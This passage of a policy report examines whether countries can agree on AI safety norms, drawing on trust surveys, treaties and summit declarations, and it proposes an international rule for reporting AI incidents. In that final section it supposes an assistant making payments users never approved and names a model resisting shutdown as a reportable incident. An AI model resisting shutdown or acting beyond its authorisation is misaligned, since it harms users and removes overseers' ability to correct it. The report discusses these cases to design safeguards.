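A government may also present its own demands as its people's culture. For example, a ministry might ask the company to stop its assistant from explaining why people were refused benefits, claiming that the public respects officials and doesn't expect reasons. The company could check this claim against independent evidence, and the existing evidence doesn't support it. People in China choose transparency about as often as Americans do, and AlgoSoc found equally strong support for a right to complain in six very different countries. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that people don't want reasons, because some of the Indian housing applicants who didn't challenge officials were afraid to.

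The company should also consider who would benefit from a request. If it mainly shields the ministry from complaints, the company should want much stronger proof that the public agrees than it would for a request to use more formal grammar. A setting that lets each person turn reasons off would be a practical test of what people want. If they really don't want reasons, the ministry loses nothing by leaving the choice to them.

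If a law still forces the company to restrict the assistant's answers, the company could have the assistant tell users that local law prevents it from answering, so that they don't mistake the restriction for the assistant's best answer or for local custom. If the law also forbids this notice, the company has to choose between misleading its users and withdrawing the feature.

Countries can reasonably require more than the common minimum, as the European Union does by giving borrowers a right to human review. A simple rule would be to let national law add safeguards but not remove them. A government could still abuse that rule by requiring the assistant to record every user's name and calling this oversight, when the main effect would be to let the state see who had asked what.

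## Can countries agree on safety norms when their publics trust different authorities?

Countries can probably agree on a few requirements for AI developers, as long as each country enforces them at home. Most people in every country surveyed support international law on AI, but no foreign power has enough of their trust to enforce it everywhere. Rivalry between the United States and China and the difficulty of checking whether anyone keeps a promise about software are both bigger obstacles than public opinion.

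### Support for international rules

In the Melbourne survey, 76 per cent of people agreed that international law should regulate AI, and 9 per cent disagreed. Support ranged from 60 to 86 per cent across the 47 countries, and in most of them it was higher than for any other kind of regulation. Gillespie and colleagues suggest this may be because people realise how often AI crosses borders. Chile's regulators, for example, have little power over a company that trains its models in California.

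People gave up nothing by agreeing, but a real treaty would limit what their own government could decide alone. When people in seven countries had to choose, they preferred international rules everywhere except in China and the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who favour international cooperation even when it means giving up some sovereignty were keener on international rules, so the choices seem to reflect real views about sovereignty.

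The survey question also left open what the law would require, but published principles seem to offer an answer. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, but the researchers saw a global convergence on these five.

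Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents used the same words for different things. Under "transparency", some recommended that organisations disclose their use of AI, while others recommended disclosing source code, the system's limitations, the name of whoever was responsible or even the sums invested. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. The researchers had no separate heading for contestability. They counted "redress" and "challenge" under justice and fairness, along with equality and diversity, so a government could endorse fairness and still give someone refused a loan no way to appeal.

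The convergence was also less than global. American and British bodies issued 34 of the 84 documents. No African or South American country had issued its own, and the list names no issuer in China. Chinese institutions did publish the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019, which also call for transparency, but using the same word again doesn't show that they agree on what it means.

Many participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how AI ethics travels between societies, said that widely used frameworks assume particular meanings of harm and fairness. They also said that institutions leave little room to adapt the frameworks and that inequality affects who gets to write them. An international norm is less open to the objection about meanings if it describes an action, stating who must report what to whom, and by when.

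### Whose regulator would people trust?

Even a precise rule needs somebody to enforce it, and publics disagree much more about whom to trust with that. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively. The first two columns come from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, and the last comes from a News International article on the 2026 survey by Silver and colleagues at Pew.

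| Authority | Trust, 25 countries, 2025 | Distrust, 25 countries, 2025 | Trust, seven middle-income countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 43% |

These are medians across countries, not shares of the world's population, although Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported the 2025 figures as percentages of "people".

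The two surveys cover different countries, so they don't show that the world has shifted its trust from the EU to China. Nine of the 25 countries surveyed in 2025 were EU members, where people were rating their own union. Among the other countries, the median for the EU was 48 per cent. The 2026 median covers only middle-income countries, and the countries where people trusted China most include Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN described the result more broadly in *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), as a Chinese lead among 12 countries and regions.

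In 2025, more people trusted China to regulate AI than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, all middle-income countries. China's general image has also improved. According to CNA's *China and Xi are seen more favourably than the US and Trump* (2026), Pew found only six countries where people still viewed the US more positively than China. But *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries that found China ahead of the US on AI capability and behind it on trust.

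When people say whether they trust a country to regulate AI, they seem to be judging the country more than its AI rules. Among Turks with a favourable view of the US, 57 per cent trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Turks with a favourable view of China were also more likely to trust it on AI than those with an unfavourable view, by 55 to 21 per cent. In Australia, 53 per cent of people on the political right trusted the US on AI, compared with 15 per cent on the left. Most people know of no AI law in their own country, so few can have compared American rules with Chinese ones. A trade war or an election could therefore change these figures even if neither country changed how it regulates AI.

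Even so, some publics tend to trust both the US and China. In Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, at least half of people trusted the US, more trusted China than distrusted it, and most trusted the EU. Distrust was sharpest between rivals, with only 13 per cent of Americans and 7 per cent of Japanese people trusting China. The EU would not be an easy compromise, because only 43 per cent of Americans and a third or fewer of people in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil trusted it.

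National enforcement avoids making people answer to a foreign power they distrust. It is hardly more popular on average, since a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country, but voters in a democracy can replace a government that does the job badly.

### Agreeing on what to do but not why

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people settle on a particular course of action without agreeing on the principle behind it. One person may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake, another because the ecosystem depends on it, and a third because it might one day yield a medicine, but all three can vote for the same law. Sunstein contrasted this with cases where people agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires, which is closer to what Jobin and colleagues found.

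The condition for such an agreement is simple. A rule *R* is acceptable if, for every country *i*,

*u*ᵢ(*R*) > *u*ᵢ(no rule)

where *u*ᵢ is how good country *i* considers the outcome by its own standards. The countries don't need the same *u*. Each only has to prefer having the rule to not having it.

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) apply similar reasoning to relations between East Asia and the West. They argue that people often underestimate how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. Countries with different values can still cooperate, because they don't need common standards for every use of AI and can sometimes agree on practice without agreeing on principle.

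They would leave some matters to each region, such as health care, where cultures may weigh the trade-offs differently and may need separate standards. They consider agreement more important for military AI, which could escalate a conflict faster than people can react, and for systems that one region develops and another uses. The last group now includes most of the assistants discussed in this report.

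Their argument draws on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. Several of the scholars had attended or knew of meetings about the geopolitics of Chinese AI that excluded Chinese participants. This is good evidence of mistrust among experts, but it can't show how much of it comes from misunderstanding. The Chinese and American publics have similar views on transparency, which gives the argument some support.

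Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) and set out its limits. An agreement may collapse when a new case makes the hidden disagreement matter. It is a stopgap for urgent problems, and people may dispute whether a problem is urgent enough to need one. If it is carelessly worded, it may contain no real agreement on policy and only add another set of AI principles to the many that exist.

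A different objection is that countries should not set their values aside. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) argues that values such as justice and dignity gain depth when cultures challenge and reinterpret one another, so countries lose something by avoiding the argument. This is a good reason to keep the discussion going, but a weaker reason to delay a rule that all sides already prefer to having none, because they can still argue about its purpose after they adopt it.

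### What governments have signed

The table lists six kinds of agreement that governments have already tried. The American position changed with the government. President Joe Biden's administration accepted the first two, and President Donald Trump's dealt with the rest.

| Agreement or proposal | What it contains | Who enforces it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024 | Duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Each party, which reports to the others | Signed | Took no part in drafting |
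| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government for itself | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Shared aims, including open, transparent and safe AI | Nobody | Declined | Signed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed July 2025 | A new body, probably based in Shanghai | Not settled in the proposal | Not a sponsor | Proposed it |
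| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, created August 2025 | Yearly scientific reports and meetings of governments | Nobody | Voted against the panel's membership | Supported the process |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Shared aims and voluntary projects | Nobody | Signed | Signed |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only binding treaty of the six. Its convention covers several safeguards that people want. Where appropriate, parties must seek to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. When a system significantly affects human rights, parties must also give the people affected enough information to contest decisions and a way to complain to an authority. The treaty takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council.

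The drafters reached agreement partly by leaving a lot open. Parties must apply the treaty's duties to public authorities, but can choose "other appropriate measures" for private companies. The EU could therefore rely on the AI Act and the US on its credit laws, so someone refused a loan might have quite different rights in Berlin and Boston. The treaty also exempts activities that protect national security. Sunstein's idea helps explain how governments with such different laws could sign one text. Stix and Maas's warning about loose wording explains why signing may change little.

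More countries backed the summit declarations, which committed them to less. About 60 signed in Paris, and more than 80 endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But the US and the UK refused to sign in Paris despite the weak wording. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. In New Delhi, the US agreed to shared aims by endorsing a voluntary declaration, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI altogether.

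The UN process avoids supervision by separating facts from rules. Its panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, assesses the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. Governments discuss AI at an annual dialogue, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military uses. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US voting against. That vote can't have been about a clash of cultural values, because the panel has no power to impose any.

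China's proposed organisation has the opposite problem. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help poorer countries benefit from AI, which many governments would welcome. But people in Japan and the US would initially have little trust in a body based in Shanghai, however good its rules were. An American-led body would face similar distrust in many European countries.

The nuclear understanding is the best example of an incompletely theorised agreement between the two rivals. Biden and President Xi Jinping did not need to agree about democracy or about who should lead in AI. Each had his own reason not to let software start a nuclear war. The understanding is very narrow and includes no inspections or penalties. Seth (2026) reported in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* that technology was high on the agenda for a summit between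 Trump and Xi planned for September 2026. A broader deal would be harder to reach because it would affect products that both countries sell.

### Rivalry, companies and verification

Public opinion seems to give governments room to cooperate. EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* reports a Pew survey in which 43 per cent of Americans considered US leadership in AI extremely or very important, while 22 per cent attached little or no importance to it. Many Americans, then, don't have strong feelings about the race. Those who do care might also support safety rules that bind China equally. A politician could still turn them against a treaty by presenting it as a concession to China, since few Americans trust China on AI.

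Rivalry between states is a bigger obstacle because a government may refuse a rule that benefits it if the rule benefits its rival more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 with a formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is what a country gains from an agreement, *W* is what its rival gains, *k* is how much the country cares about the gap, and *U* is what the agreement is worth to the country. Suppose a safety rule would bring the US and China 12 units of benefit each. Since there is no gap, both should accept. But if each believes it will gain 10 and its rival 14, and *k* is 3, each values the rule at 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, and both refuse.

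This example shows how misunderstanding and rivalry can reinforce each other. If the two governments learned that they would gain equally from the rule, they could agree without becoming friendlier. But if the rule favoured one side, better understanding would only confirm the other side's suspicion. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues are right that correcting misperceptions could help, but doing so would not remove a real conflict of interest.

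Scientists can sometimes correct such misperceptions when governments can't. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists exchanged views throughout the Cold War. The public may also trust experts more than governments. In the Melbourne survey, at least 78 per cent of people in both advanced and emerging economies had moderate or high confidence in their country's universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest. For their government, the figure was 58 per cent in advanced economies and 65 per cent in emerging ones. But people may trust another country's scientists less than their own.

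Cooperation among allies is easier. The News International reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised in September 2026 to work on AI safety with Canada, the UK and other partners. Such a group could test a rule and show that it is affordable. But the group might also convince China that the rule is a Western project, unless it lets outsiders join on the same terms.

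Commercial interest could help or hinder an agreement. A company that sells one model in 100 countries would rather fill in one form than 100, but it would also rather not reveal faults that might drive away customers or help competitors. So companies will probably support common rules on format more readily than rules that make them disclose something new.

Rivals can safely promise each other less when they can't check compliance, and some norms are much easier to check than others. Anyone with an account can check whether an assistant admits to being an AI. An inspector can test whether an agent asks before it spends money, though the agent might behave differently after an update. Outsiders have no comparable way to test a secret military model. When governments can't verify a norm, they have to rely on each side's own interest in following it, as they do with the nuclear understanding.

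### One rule for reporting accidents

Reporting serious AI incidents is a good candidate for an international norm, because a fault in a widely used model can cause harm in many countries. If an assistant started making payments its users had not approved, and a bank in Brazil noticed first, banks in Germany and India that use the same model would want to know that day.

The rule could require a developer to tell the authority in the affected country within 15 days of learning that its model has caused a death, a serious injury or a large financial loss, or has resisted shutdown. That authority would then have to send a technical summary, without personal data, to every other participating country where the model is in use. The table gives one reason that each of five governments might offer for the same rule, though each could give others.

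| Capital | Possible reason for the rule | Who might value it most |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | Authorities can't protect people's rights if they don't know about violations | Affected people and regulators |
| Washington | Early warning protects national security and American customers | Security agencies and businesses |
| Beijing | The state needs to contain faults before they cause disorder | Central and provincial authorities |
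| New Delhi | Public services should not depend on a foreign model with hidden faults | Ministries that buy AI |
| Brasília | Consumers should not be the last to learn that a product is unsafe | Consumer bodies and courts |

Existing laws contain parts of such a rule. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must normally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. A 2025 California law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents set much shorter deadlines, in some cases one hour, but they cover an AI fault only if it counts as a cybersecurity incident.

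Governments would soon disagree about what counts as an incident. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party might be a serious failure in Beijing and normal behaviour in Brussels. The EU's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which China would not want foreign authorities to assess. Stix and Maas expect such agreements to fail in this way, when a new case exposes a disagreement that the text had avoided. The parties could reduce the risk by listing only physical harm, financial loss above a fixed sum and failures of human control, and excluding what a model says about politics. Each country could still require more reports at home.

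Aviation offers a model for enforcement without a world regulator. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the country where an accident happens normally investigates it, and the countries that designed, built and operated the aircraft can take part. The investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Brazil would investigate the unapproved payments and could invite the developer's home country to help. The inquiry would not depend on Brazilians trusting Washington to run it or on Americans trusting Beijing with the only copy of the report.

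Concealment would remain a problem, because a country can't tell whether a developer's silence means that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose reporting a fault would cost a developer 20 million euros in lost business, while the fine for hiding it is 100 million. A developer that cares only about money will report the fault if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. If each regulator has a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden fault, one regulator alone is not enough of a threat. If five regulators search independently and share what they find, the chance that at least one succeeds is

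1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41 per cent, and reporting becomes the cheaper choice. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, since a fault that is hard to notice in one country may be hard to notice in all five. At least one regulator would also need the power to impose the fine.

Nuclear safety shows that countries can agree to such sharing without trusting one another's regulators, though an accident may have to happen first. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Five months later, countries on both sides of the Cold War adopted a convention that requires governments to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other states. AI faults leave no radiation to detect, so a government that wants early warning would have to make sure that banks, hospitals and ordinary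 users know where to report what they notice.
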